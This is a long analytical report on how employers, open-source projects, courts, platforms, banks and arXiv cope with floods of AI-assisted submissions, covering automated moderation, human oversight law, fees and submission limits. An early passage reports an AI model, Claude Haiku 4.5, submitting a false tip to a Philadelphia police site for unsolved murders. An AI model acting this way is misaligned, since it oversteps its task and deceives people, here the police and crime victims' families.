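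When a campaign sends the same letter 100,000 times, software can group the copies and an official can answer the argument once. If a chatbot words each letter differently, the software has to group them by meaning, which is less reliable. The comment most at risk of being overlooked is one with an unusual fact, such as a pharmacist's observation that a proposed label would hide the dose. A program that sorts 100,000 letters into 20 themes may file it under "labelling" with thousands of others. An agency can weigh the pharmacist's argument without knowing whether AI helped to write it. It needs to know whether commenters are real people only if it also wants to learn how many people hold a view.

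In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Fortune reported that month that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

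Claude had nothing to gain from a false tip, so making flooding unprofitable would not have stopped it. The spam label was correct, but one correct label doesn't show how often the site mislabels real tips. If software applied the label, its decision stands unless an officer looks through the spam. A tip from a frightened witness who writes badly, gives no name and never writes again could also be marked as spam. The police couldn't ask that witness for a better version, and the victim's family would suffer for the mistake.

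### Abuse, savings or neither?

In these cases, the heaviest delegation did not occur where abuse was worst, which counts against the explanation that abuse drove institutions to automate. curl had clear evidence of bad faith, but it removed the reward for bug reports and kept people in charge. Employers delegated the most, and those the ICO spoke to mainly wanted to save time on jobs that had always attracted many applicants. That fits the explanation that institutions automate to save money. But the number of applications has also grown, and AI has made application letters less informative, so employers who already had the software now have more reason to rely on it. The growth in good bug reports, and perhaps in court filings, fits the other rival explanation, that AI helps more honest people make submissions.

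Courts and patent offices haven't handed over the final decision to AI, largely because the law requires a judge or an examiner to make it. Where the law doesn't require this, who a mistake harms seems to matter. An employer who wrongly rejects a good applicant usually has another good one among the remaining 290 and never learns of the error. If the curl project wrongly rejects a report, the flaw stays in its own program. These are only a few cases, and they differ in other ways, but they suggest that gatekeepers delegate most readily when a wrongful rejection harms someone else.

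| Intake | Degree of delegation | Ease of checking | Cost of a wrongful rejection | Legal duty to consider each item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applications | From advising to deciding with no usable appeal | Hard before the person starts work | A lost job for the applicant, usually little for the employer | None in general, but British applicants can contest a fully automated rejection |
| Bug reports to curl | None, since maintainers decide | Fairly easy, by reproducing the bug | A flaw that attackers may find | None |
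| Court filings | Sorting | Easy for citations, hard for arguments | A lost home, claim or defence | Yes, and a judge must rule |
| Agencies: patent applications | Sorting and advice at most, since examiners decide | Slow, because it requires a search of earlier inventions | A lost patent, though the applicant can appeal | Yes, in Japan once somebody requests examination |
| Agencies: public comments | Sorting | Moderate for facts, hard for the writer's identity | A missed fact and a worse rule | American agencies must consider relevant points but needn't answer each letter |
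| Agencies: police tips | At least sorting, and more if nobody reads the spam | Hard, especially if the tip is anonymous | Lost evidence | Little or none |

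## How much human oversight remains on platforms and in banks?

Social media platforms and banks leave more decisions to machines than any other institution described so far except email providers. Platforms decide which posts and accounts break their rules (content moderation), and banks decide which payments look fraudulent. Both make enormous numbers of decisions, often within seconds, because a shopper is standing at a till or a video is already spreading. Both also relied on machines before chatbots existed, and banks have scored card payments with neural networks since the early 1990s. The history of both therefore helps to separate the effect of volume and speed from the effect of adversaries who now have AI.

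### Twenty-one million decisions a day

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict a post or an account. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement must include the facts, the rule the user broke, how to seek redress and whether the platform used automated means. Platforms also send a copy to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. In early September 2026 it held 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, about 21 million a day, from 367 platforms. The platforms classed 43% of these decisions as fully automated.

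The other 57% include decisions that were partly automated. If people spent one minute on each, the work would take nearly 29,000 people working seven hours every day. They probably spent less than a minute on many of these decisions, or decided many items with one click.

The 43% is also an average across very different businesses. Two of the three most common violations concern unsafe products and consumer information, which suggests that online marketplaces supply many of the statements. Platforms fill in the database themselves, and *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) cites an early study that found inconsistencies and non-compliance in their submissions.

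TikTok's share of removals made without human review is far above the average. In the first half of 2026, it removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Drecksler's *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026).

### How much of this is due to volume?

IT-Online reports that TikTok removed 184 million videos worldwide between January and March 2026, about 0.5% of all uploads. That implies roughly 400 million uploads a day, too many for people to watch, so software has to pick out the suspicious ones.

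Checking what the software picks out is a much smaller job. TikTok has 3,738 moderators for the EU. If they did nothing else, they could spend just under two minutes on each of the 104 million removals. They have other work, such as handling users' reports, and a dangerous video may reach many people while it waits for a moderator. But TikTok could have people confirm many more removals than they do now if it were willing to pay for that or accept some delay.

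TikTok's figures from before ChatGPT also suggest that volume explains only part of the change. *Tiktok transparency report moderation 113 million videos*, a news article from September 2022, reported that automated systems removed around 48 million of the 113 million videos taken down in one quarter of that year.

| Videos TikTok removed in one quarter | 2022 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 113 million | 184 million |
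| By automated systems | 48 million | 178 million |
| Other removals | 65 million | 6 million |

Machines took on the extra 71 million removals a quarter that came with TikTok's growth, and they also took over about 59 million of the kind people used to make. If TikTok had automated only to cope with growth, people would still be handling about 65 million a quarter. The most likely reasons for the additional shift are better classifiers and lower costs. These figures don't show how many of the removed videos were AI-generated. People posting with AI may account for some of the growth in volume, but that can't easily explain why human moderators now handle less than a tenth as many removals as before.

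### Fewer moderators

The number of TikTok moderators for the EU has fallen by 41% from 6,354 in October 2024, while the number of users has grown. The cut came before 2026, and TikTok has since added 64 people. Israel's *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (2026) reports that layoffs in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers, as the platforms turned to AI and moved some of the work elsewhere. Some of the lost jobs may therefore still exist in another country. Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026) reports that dismissed workers are fighting the cuts.

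Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in June 2026 that AI did half of its content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which relies on the Financial Times, describes a plan for AI to take over more than 90% of the review workload for specific content formats by the end of the year. The 90% refers to this workload, not to staff as Hutchinson's title says.

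In November several Meta employees told the Guardian about the company's move to AI content moderation. Some teams had lost half or two thirds of their staff, according to a passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). Employees said the AI often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users now found it harder to get a mistake corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports both the employees' criticisms and Meta's reply.

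Meta and its employees could both be right. Suppose human moderators get 5% of decisions wrong in every language, while the AI gets 4.1% wrong in the major languages, which account for 95% of decisions, and 9% wrong in the others. The AI's overall error rate would be about 4.35%, 13% lower than the human rate, but people who post in the smaller languages would face almost twice as many mistakes as before.

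### What appeals show

Users can appeal to the platform itself. In two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users in the EU appealed, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). People who know they broke the rules are less likely to appeal, so 30% is not the error rate for all of the platforms' decisions.

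Two platforms can have the same share of successful appeals but very different error rates. The table shows two imaginary platforms that each remove a million posts and judge every appeal correctly.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts wrongly removed | 20,000 (2%) | 100,000 (10%) |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 14,000 | 14,000 |
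| Appeals that succeed | 30% | 30% |

Platform B makes five times as many mistakes, but its appeal figures are identical because a smaller share of its wronged users complain. Its appeal form may be harder to find. Improving the filter could even raise the share of appeals that succeed, if it mainly reduced the number of hopeless appeals.

Dividing reversals by all removals tends to understate the error rate. TikTok reinstated 8.8 million of the 184 million videos it removed worldwide in early 2026, or 4.8%. TikTok (2026) presented the previous quarter's figure, also under 5%, as data about the accuracy of its moderation. But this method counts a wrongly removed video as a correct removal if its owner does not pursue an appeal. Unless TikTok reinstates many videos that broke its rules, 4.8% is closer to a minimum error rate for its removals.

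TikTok also said that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the EU in late 2025 had been "confirmed as correct", as Social Media Today reported. This is much better evidence than a count of appeals if people checked a random sample of the decisions, but it has the same weakness if "confirmed" just means that nobody successfully appealed. Even if the figure is accurate, an error rate of 2.4% would mean about 2.3 million wrongful removals in the first half of 2026, or 13,000 a day.

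### Suspended accounts

Losing an account can be much worse than losing a post, particularly for someone who sells through it. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body certified under the DSA, reviews platforms' decisions free of charge for users. It began accepting disputes about account suspensions in June 2025 and had received more than 14,000 by March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Meta's employees have warned of mass account removals, according to Ζώταλη's *Meta* (2026), an article in the Greek edition of HuffPost.

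These reports document a wave of complaints, but they can't show how many suspensions were wrong. More than 5,000 of the 14,000 requests fell within the centre's remit. For each of these, the centre asked the platform for the last post that had supposedly broken the rules. Platforms usually said they couldn't find it or sent something of little use, such as the user's profile text. The centre could review fewer than 150 suspensions, and it disagreed with the platform in 35% of them. This figure may not be typical of the rest, because platforms may have sent posts mainly when they had a good case or the post was easy to find.

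When a platform sends nothing, the centre decides in the user's favour by default, and these default decisions make up 72% of the total. In the roughly 2,900 disputes of all kinds where it saw the content, the centre overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions. It overturned 52% of decisions to remove a post and 63% of decisions to leave up a post that somebody had reported. Platforms can therefore err often both in removing posts and in leaving them up, although these disputes, like other appeals, are unrepresentative.

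The centre takes 65 days on average to reach a decision, and its decisions don't bind the platform. A shop that depends on Instagram could go out of business while it waits, so the appeal is barely usable by the standard used for job applications.

### One payment through a bank

Suppose a customer in Leeds uses her banking app to send £4,800 to a builder she has never paid before. The details differ from bank to bank, but the payment usually passes through four stages.

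First, software scores the payment in a fraction of a second. It compares the amount with her past payments and checks whether the payment comes from her usual phone, whether the payee's name matches the account, and whether other customers have reported that account. It may also check how she types, since a criminal with her password may type differently.

The bank then compares the score with its thresholds. If the score is low, the payment goes through. If it is in the middle range, she sees a warning that she can dismiss. If it is high, the bank's system stops the payment automatically. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

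The held payment goes into a queue for an analyst, who can see the score, some of the reasons for it and the history of both accounts. Unlike the software, the analyst can spend minutes on the payment and notice, for example, that the customer recently took out a loan for home improvements.

Finally, someone from the bank contacts the customer. If a thief has taken over her account, one call can settle the matter. A call is less reliable against authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks the customer into sending the money herself. The criminal may have told her that the bank's staff are involved in the fraud and coached her on what to say.

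A card payment in a shop skips most of this human oversight. The software has to approve or decline it while the customer waits, and a person at the bank gets involved only if the customer calls afterwards.

Staff in bank branches can still use their own judgment. Under a British scheme called the Banking Protocol, they call the police when they suspect a customer is being defrauded. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) describes two customers who had paid roofers £16,000 for work on their gutters and came into a branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The police arrested both roofers, who were waiting outside in their van. A filter could have flagged the second large payment, but it could not have detected the van. In 2025 the scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls and saved customers £58.8 million, or almost £4,900 per call.

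### False alarms when fraud is rare

UK Finance, which represents more than 300 financial firms, reports that criminals stole £1.28 billion in 4.06 million cases of payment fraud in 2025. The amount stolen was 4% higher than in 2024. Customers whom criminals had tricked into paying lost about £576 million of this, according to its press release. Banks prevented another £1.68 billion in unauthorised fraud, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal without the customer's consent.

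These are large sums, but the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) estimates that fraud affects only about one payment in 10,000. By comparison, about half of the submissions to Clarkesworld were unwanted.

When fraud is this rare, even a very accurate filter stops more legitimate payments than fraudulent ones. Suppose that 300 of every million attempted payments are fraudulent. A filter stops 200 of them, which leaves about one fraud in 10,000 completed payments, close to the Irish figure. If the filter also stops 0.1% of legitimate payments, it produces about 1,000 false alarms, so only one alert in six is a real fraud. To make half the alerts correct without missing more fraud, the bank would have to reduce its false positive rate to 0.02%.

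At ten minutes each, the 1,200 alerts would take 200 hours, or a day's work for about 29 analysts. Without the filter, reviewing a million payments in a day would take 24,000 analysts. Volume and speed are therefore enough to explain why banks automated the first decision, whether or not criminals have AI.

Banks rarely publish their false alarm rates. UK Finance counts a case only if somebody lost money, so its figures leave out a customer whose rent arrived late because the bank held the payment. If, for illustration, banks wrongly stopped 0.1% of payments, someone who makes 500 payments a year would have one stopped every two years on average. That average seems tolerable, but people who often send money abroad or have irregular incomes may look suspicious again and again.

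The bank can count the fraud it misses more easily, because victims complain, and it also pays for much of that fraud. British banks have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment fraud since October 2024, and in the first year victims got back 88% of the losses that the rules cover. Wrongly holding a payment usually does the bank little harm beyond annoying a customer, so the refund rules give banks a reason to lower their thresholds for holding payments, which stops more legitimate ones.

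### Deepfakes and invented customers

AI can help criminals deceive banks or their customers. To open an account, a criminal may use a synthetic identity, which combines real details, such as somebody's national insurance number, with invented ones. Banks often ask new customers to film their faces, and a criminal can feed the app a deepfake (an AI-generated video of a person) instead of live footage from the camera.

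The fraud-detection companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin describe these methods in a foreword to the UK Finance report, but give no figures for how often criminals use them. BioCatch counted 62% more attempted scams in 2025 at nine British financial institutions. It sells protection against scams, and its count doesn't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't.

In November 2024 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network warned that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, often in the identity documents of people opening accounts. Banks frequently found the fakes when they checked the documents a second time. The increase in reports may reflect staff learning to look for deepfakes, so the warning shows that banks face them but not how much money they lose to them.

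Fraudsters can also get past a bank's filter by using deepfakes to persuade an honest customer to pay. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong, who was authorized to instruct the bank, transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were deepfakes.

In Britain, losses from impersonation fell to a record low in 2025, as did losses from "CEO fraud", in which criminals pose as a company's boss. If the cases above were common, these losses should have risen, though banks may have stopped a growing number of impersonators. Losses from purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs, and AI may well help with those, since it can keep up a false romance for months. In Ireland the value of payment fraud rose by 27% in 2025, but the number of fraudulent payments barely changed, so there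 is no sign of a flood there. The figures give little reason to think that criminals' use of AI is why banks rely on machines.

### What European law requires

Three European laws limit how far an institution can leave decisions to a machine, and each applies at a different point.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

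The word "solely" creates an obvious loophole for nominal review. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the score was calculated.

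The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fraud scores, if banks close accounts largely because of them. It is less clear that holding one payment for a day has a significant enough effect. The GDPR's preamble also mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which a law may authorise automated decisions.

The DSA lets platforms make initial moderation decisions by machine but restricts automation on appeal. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Platforms must have qualified staff supervise decisions on these complaints and may not make them solely by automated means. At three minutes each, the 165 million appeals in two years would have taken about 2,400 full-time staff across all platforms, so real human review of appeals is affordable. However, Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta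 may have breached DSA* reports the Commission's provisional view that Meta hasn't given users a compliant way to challenge moderation decisions.

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires the makers of high-risk systems to build them so that the people overseeing them can understand the output, override it, stop the system and stay aware of automation bias. The rules for the main list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and credit assessment, were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

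Even then, Article 14 will require little human oversight of most of the decisions described here. The list's entry on credit assessment exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and no entry covers ordinary content moderation.

### Can a rule requiring oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks many such rules give false reassurance. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people can't do what these policies expect, since they follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. In his view, the rules then do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it, and the agency and the vendor can blame that person if something goes wrong. Green made a similar point in 2025 about Google's bans on Gmail accounts, saying that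 the human overseers "are on a tight schedule" (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that the planned form of oversight works, before they adopt it. The public would then review and approve the plan democratically. This could stop a bad system that no individual reviewer has the power to reject. The process would be harder to apply to private banks. A regulator would probably have to take the public's place, and publishing the details of a fraud filter would help criminals.

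Defenders of human oversight accept much of Green's evidence. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) addresses the charge that oversight merely legitimises imperfect systems. It proposes to judge oversight by whether it reduces risk. To succeed, overseers need the power to change the outcome, enough information about the case, control over their own actions and the right intentions. Software design, training and working conditions can help or hinder them. On this view, the failures Green describes are reasons to fix these conditions. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) adds that people trust a system more if they know a person is involved. This also supports Green's worry, because people may trust the system more even when the person involved can't do the job.

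The disagreement is over whether institutions will pay for those conditions when a cheaper version satisfies the law. TikTok's staffing gives some reason to doubt that they will, and so do the employers who believed their managers were making decisions that software was making. But Green's argument is weaker against appeals than against routine sign-off. Almost 50 million reversals corrected decisions that affected users, and the person who hears an appeal, unlike most reviewers, has an argument from somebody who thinks the machine got it wrong.

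### What different forms of oversight can detect

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three oversight roles. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and one "over the loop" sets goals and reviews overall performance. In practice, platforms and banks combine four kinds of work.

| Form of oversight | What it can detect | What it misses |
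|---|---|---|
| Reviewing each case | A mistake in one case, before it does harm | Patterns across cases, and subtle mistakes when time is short |
| Handling appeals | Mistakes that the affected person notices and contests | People who give up or never find out, and most items wrongly let through |
| Auditing random samples | The overall error rate, including mistakes nobody complains about | Most individual victims, very rare errors and problems confined to small groups |
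| Setting thresholds | Nothing directly, but it determines how many errors of each kind occur | Any error that the other three haven't measured |

A sample large enough to measure the average error rate can still miss an important problem. In the example of an AI that gets 9% of decisions wrong in smaller languages, a random sample of 750 decisions would include about 38 in those languages, of which three or four would be wrong. If the AI were as accurate as the human moderators, about two would be wrong, and the auditors couldn't reliably tell these results apart. They would need to sample more decisions in the smaller languages.

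Banks have a similar difficulty with very rare errors. If one approved payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, an analyst has to check 10,000 at random to find one fraud on average, so banks learn about missed fraud mainly from its victims. To find out how many honest payments they stop, banks can let a small random sample of suspicious payments through and see which ones lead to complaints. Some will be fraudulent, and the bank has to cover those losses, but it can't get the same information from customers who gave up and paid another way.

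*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends choosing the form of oversight according to the stakes, with individual approval for large sums or vulnerable people. A bank might let software decide on a £20 card payment and have an analyst look at every suspicious transfer above £5,000. The customer in Leeds, whose £4,800 falls below that limit, would then depend on whoever chose it. If managers raise the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the bank stops another 1,000 legitimate payments in every million. That is more than an analyst could release in three weeks, and the managers may never look at any of them.

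## Can institutions limit the flood without judging content?

Filters and human reviewers have to judge each item, but an institution can also reduce a flood without examining what anyone has written. It can charge for each submission, limit how many each person may send, accept work only from people it has some reason to trust, or cut off the money that makes flooding worthwhile. All of these measures also burden honest senders, some much more than others.

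### What a $1 fee would do

Suppose a spammer expects to earn $0.002 per item. An honest job applicant sends 50 applications and expects one offer, which she values at $10,000. Another applicant has an AI agent apply for 2,000 jobs and expects the same result.

| Sender | Items | Expected return | Cost at 1 cent each | Cost at $1 each | Cost at $6 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer | 1,000,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $6,000,000 |
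| Applicant with an AI agent | 2,000 | $10,000 | $20 | $2,000 | $12,000 |
| Honest applicant | 50 | $10,000 | $0.50 | $50 | $300 |

A $1 fee is 500 times what the spammer expects to earn per item, and even a one-cent fee would make his spam unprofitable. The applicant with the AI agent still profits at $1, because each application is worth $5 to him. To stop him, the fee has to rise above $5, which would cost the honest applicant more than $250. That is still a good investment if she has the money, but someone who has been out of work for months may not have it.

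Employers could refund the fee to genuine applicants, but someone would have to read each application to identify them, and the fee was supposed to save that work.

### Postage paid in computing time

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed requiring computation instead of payment from senders. The recipient's mail program would accept a message only if the sender's computer had solved a puzzle based on the text, the time and the recipient's address. Each address produces a different puzzle, so a spammer can't solve one and reuse the answer for other recipients. One of the puzzles is to find a square root modulo a large prime. With the small prime 23, for example, 5 is a square root of 2, because 5 × 5 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. For a prime about 300 digits long, finding the root takes roughly a thousand multiplications,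 while checking it takes one.

If a computer must solve a ten-second puzzle for each message, it can send at most 8,640 messages a day. Recipients could exempt their regular correspondents. For wanted bulk mail, such as a conference announcement, a central authority with a secret shortcut would solve the puzzles for a fee.

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be. They first considered a spammer who buys his own computers, which cost about $1 a day each to run, and wants $1 a day in profit from each. Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per message and might do so again if spam became scarce. At that price, a computer has to send 2,000 messages a day to bring in $2. To stop it from sending more, each puzzle has to take at least 43 seconds.

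They thought spammers were more likely to hijack other people's computers and solve the puzzles on those for free. If spammers had a million of these machines, reducing spam to 1% of legitimate mail would require puzzles that took nearly six minutes each, limiting each machine to about 250 messages a day.

The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists, so the limit on a hijacked machine would be only about four times normal use. Laurie and Clayton then examined a day of outgoing mail from about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider. Between 0.62% and 1.56% of customers sent more than the puzzles would allow in a day, depending on which of the two calculations set the difficulty. Because many people turn on a computer only shortly before they send mail, Laurie and Clayton also considered hourly rates, by which the puzzles would obstruct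 5% to 13% of customers.

Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines made the idea unusable for email, according to a post on CircleID. The post also describes how two other researchers, Camp and Liu, tried to rescue it by combining puzzles with sender reputation. When a machine that has never sent mail suddenly starts, there is a more than 95% chance that it is sending spam, so it makes sense to give unknown machines harder puzzles. But someone who has just set up a legitimate mail server would get the harder puzzles too.

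### Stamps and bonds

It is harder to steal someone's money unnoticed than their spare computing time. In 2006 AOL and Yahoo announced that bulk senders could ensure delivery by buying email stamps from a company called Goodmail, at a quarter of a cent to one cent per message. Charities and campaign groups protested that senders who couldn't pay would get worse delivery. Goodmail closed in 2011. Its stamps were optional, so they could help deliver mail from companies that paid but didn't stop spammers from sending without them.

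Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash proposed a refundable version in 2004, called an attention bond. A stranger deposits a small sum, say five cents, before writing to someone. The recipient reads the message and either keeps the money or returns it. A sender whose mail is welcome pays nothing in the end. A spammer who expects to earn $0.002 per message loses money if more than one recipient in 25 keeps the bond. Each recipient judges messages only for herself, so no institution has to decide what counts as spam for everyone.

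Rao and Reiley objected that bonds would reward account theft. Someone who takes over an account with $20 in it could send 400 messages, each with a five-cent bond, to addresses he controls and claim all the bonds. The owner would lose her money as well as her account.

### Fees that institutions charge now

Patent offices charge for the size of an application as well as for filing it. According to Naito, the European Patent Office charges extra for each claim after the fifteenth and each page after the thirty-fifth. Applicants filed fewer claims after the European office introduced fees for excess claims in 2008, but they kept the same breadth of protection. Descriptions of inventions have been getting longer for two decades at offices that charge for claims but effectively not for length. Applicants therefore respond to fees, partly by shifting material into the parts of an application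 that carry no fee. Chatbots make this easier, since rewriting 30 claims as 15 used to take a patent attorney's time.

Conferences can design a fee to discourage multiple submissions. For 2026, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence set a fee of $100 per paper, but waived it if none of the paper's authors had another paper under submission. Most researchers with one paper would pay nothing, though a student might owe $100 because her supervisor, a co-author, had submitted another paper.

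### What happened when arXiv set limits

arXiv is a free website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is a suitable scholarly work. The site received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The last of these months also produced almost 9,000 support requests, about 22 for every 100 papers.

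arXiv's first new restriction applied to a type of paper. Under *Attention Authors* (2025), a notice from October of that year, its computer science section considers review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. The Decoder reports arXiv's explanation that review articles used to be rare and good, but had become one of the easiest things for "paper factories" to produce with AI. Many of them were little more than annotated lists of other papers.

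The rule saves moderators from telling good review articles from bad ones, but only by leaving that decision to journals and conferences, which are overloaded themselves. It can also pass on their mistakes. For instance, if NeurIPS wrongly rejected a position paper because of a detector's score, its author could not post it in arXiv's computer science section until another venue had accepted it.

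On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two submissions per calendar month, with no more than three active at once. Moderators had previously restricted only people who submitted far more than one researcher could plausibly write, but with AI nobody knows what that number is anymore. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Rejected papers count towards the limit, as the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed out. A careless submission therefore uses up a place the author could have given to a better paper.

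However, a paper counts only toward the limit of the person who submits it. On the blog telescoper (2026), an astrophysicist predicts that large collaborations will have different co-authors submit. Ten co-authors could post 20 papers a month between them, while someone who works alone can post two.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 42,000 papers in October, the first month under the limit. That is 4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, and the daily rate was about 1,350 in both months. Submissions had grown by an average of 3% a month over the previous two years, so the cap may have slowed growth slightly, though one month is too short to tell. A large effect was unlikely because the cap doesn't limit the total number of submissions. If everyone submitted the maximum, 21,000 people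 could produce 42,000 papers.

Some conferences count a paper toward the limit of every author on it, so co-authors can't avoid the limit by taking turns as the submitter. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, allowed each author at most 25 papers in 2025. This limit affects very few people directly, but a student can lose a paper because a professor is also an author on too many others. A lower limit would reduce submissions more, but it would also put more students in that position.

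### A cap on reviewing hours

A limit on the number of submissions does nothing about their size, and authors who may send only two have a reason to put more into each. Naito's scheme, which would keep the work that reaches reviewers within their capacity, therefore also measures how much work a submission is likely to cause. Software counts features such as a patent application's claims, pages and cited references, and divides each count by the median for past applications in the field. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the results, the score is

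S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

The weights w come from records of how long past reviews took. An ordinary application scores 1. If every weight is 1, an application with twice the median number of claims, pages and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Having few references doesn't offset having too many claims. Anyone can check the score by recounting, which isn't possible with a classifier's estimate of quality.

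The institution then fixes the number of hours its reviewers spend on submissions, for example 100 a week, and carries unfinished work over to the next week. A submission that scores below a set threshold joins the queue directly if the submitter has proved their identity and hasn't used up their allowance. For any other submission, the submitter or a representative has to wait at an office that checks their identity. If the basic wait is two hours and the score is eight times the threshold, the wait is 16 hours, which they can split into several visits.

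Naito chose waiting over a fee because people differ far more in wealth than in the hours they have each day. A chatbot can write 100,000 oversized applications almost for free, but each would require a separate wait. A company can still hire people to wait. If an application is worth $10,000, a hired person costs $30 an hour and the score is twice the threshold, the basic wait would have to exceed 166 hours to make the application unprofitable. Waiting is also hardest for people who are disabled, poor or far from an office. Naito uses the scheme to show that a system can ration access without having to judge content, use reviewers' time, accept money or let anyone clear many submissions at once, but he doesn't recommend it as it stands.

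No institution has tried the scheme, so Naito simulated it with 100,000 random combinations of assumed growth rates and capacities. In the median case, an institution that only strengthened its reviewing became overloaded in year 5, and one that used the whole scheme became overloaded in year 8. The median gain was three years. But if applicants needed less than about six years to learn how to keep their scores low, the scheme outlasted strengthened reviewing in fewer than half the cases. Naito thinks AI might help them learn within one or two years.

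The limit on submissions held up better than the score. In fields where volume grew fastest, the limit alone gained a median of three years, provided that running it took no money from reviewing. Even with the whole scheme, about half the demand exceeded capacity by year 10 in the median case. The institution would then have to turn people away by quota or lottery, or let the queue grow. Its reviewers could still properly read whatever reached them, and the people left waiting would at least know why. Naito considers a limit per person much harder to justify for courts, because access to a court is a right.

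### Getting someone to vouch for you

An institution can also screen submissions by who sends them. arXiv used to accept first-time submitters with an email address at a recognised university or research institute. Since 21 January 2026, they have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their own field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the rule was meant to reduce fraudulent submissions.

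A doctoral student in a large department can ask her supervisor for an endorsement. The rule is harder on someone at a small college, in a country with few arXiv authors, or moving into a new field, since people who have posted only in another section also need an endorsement. The rule also doesn't limit established authors who now write more. Boboris reports a sharp rise in submissions per author across open repositories, and arXiv received its record number of monthly submissions eight months after the endorsement rule. The number might have been higher without the rule, but newcomers can't be the whole problem.

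Open-source software projects have begun to keep lists of trusted contributors. Vouch, a tool that the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released in early 2026, lets a project accept contributions only from people whom a maintainer has vouched for. Maintainers can also block people, and projects can share their lists. A newcomer might write an introduction and describe the proposed change before sending any code. Reading that takes a maintainer far less time than reading a thousand lines written by a chatbot. But an unknown programmer who finds and fixes a bug may not bother to ask for approval, and when projects share lists, someone blocked by one maintainer can be blocked from other projects too.

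An attacker may also have more reason than anyone else to earn trust. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in xz Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan had done useful work on the tool for over two years before planting the backdoor. A list of trusted contributors would have included Jia Tan. Such lists work well against people who want quick results from many projects, but poorly against a patient attacker with a single target.

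### One credential per person

Limits per person fail if one person can open a hundred accounts. Email authentication doesn't prevent this, because it identifies a domain and anyone can register more domains. Checking passports would, but the institution would then hold a list of everyone's real names, which is dangerous for whistleblowers and unwelcome to many authors who use pen names.

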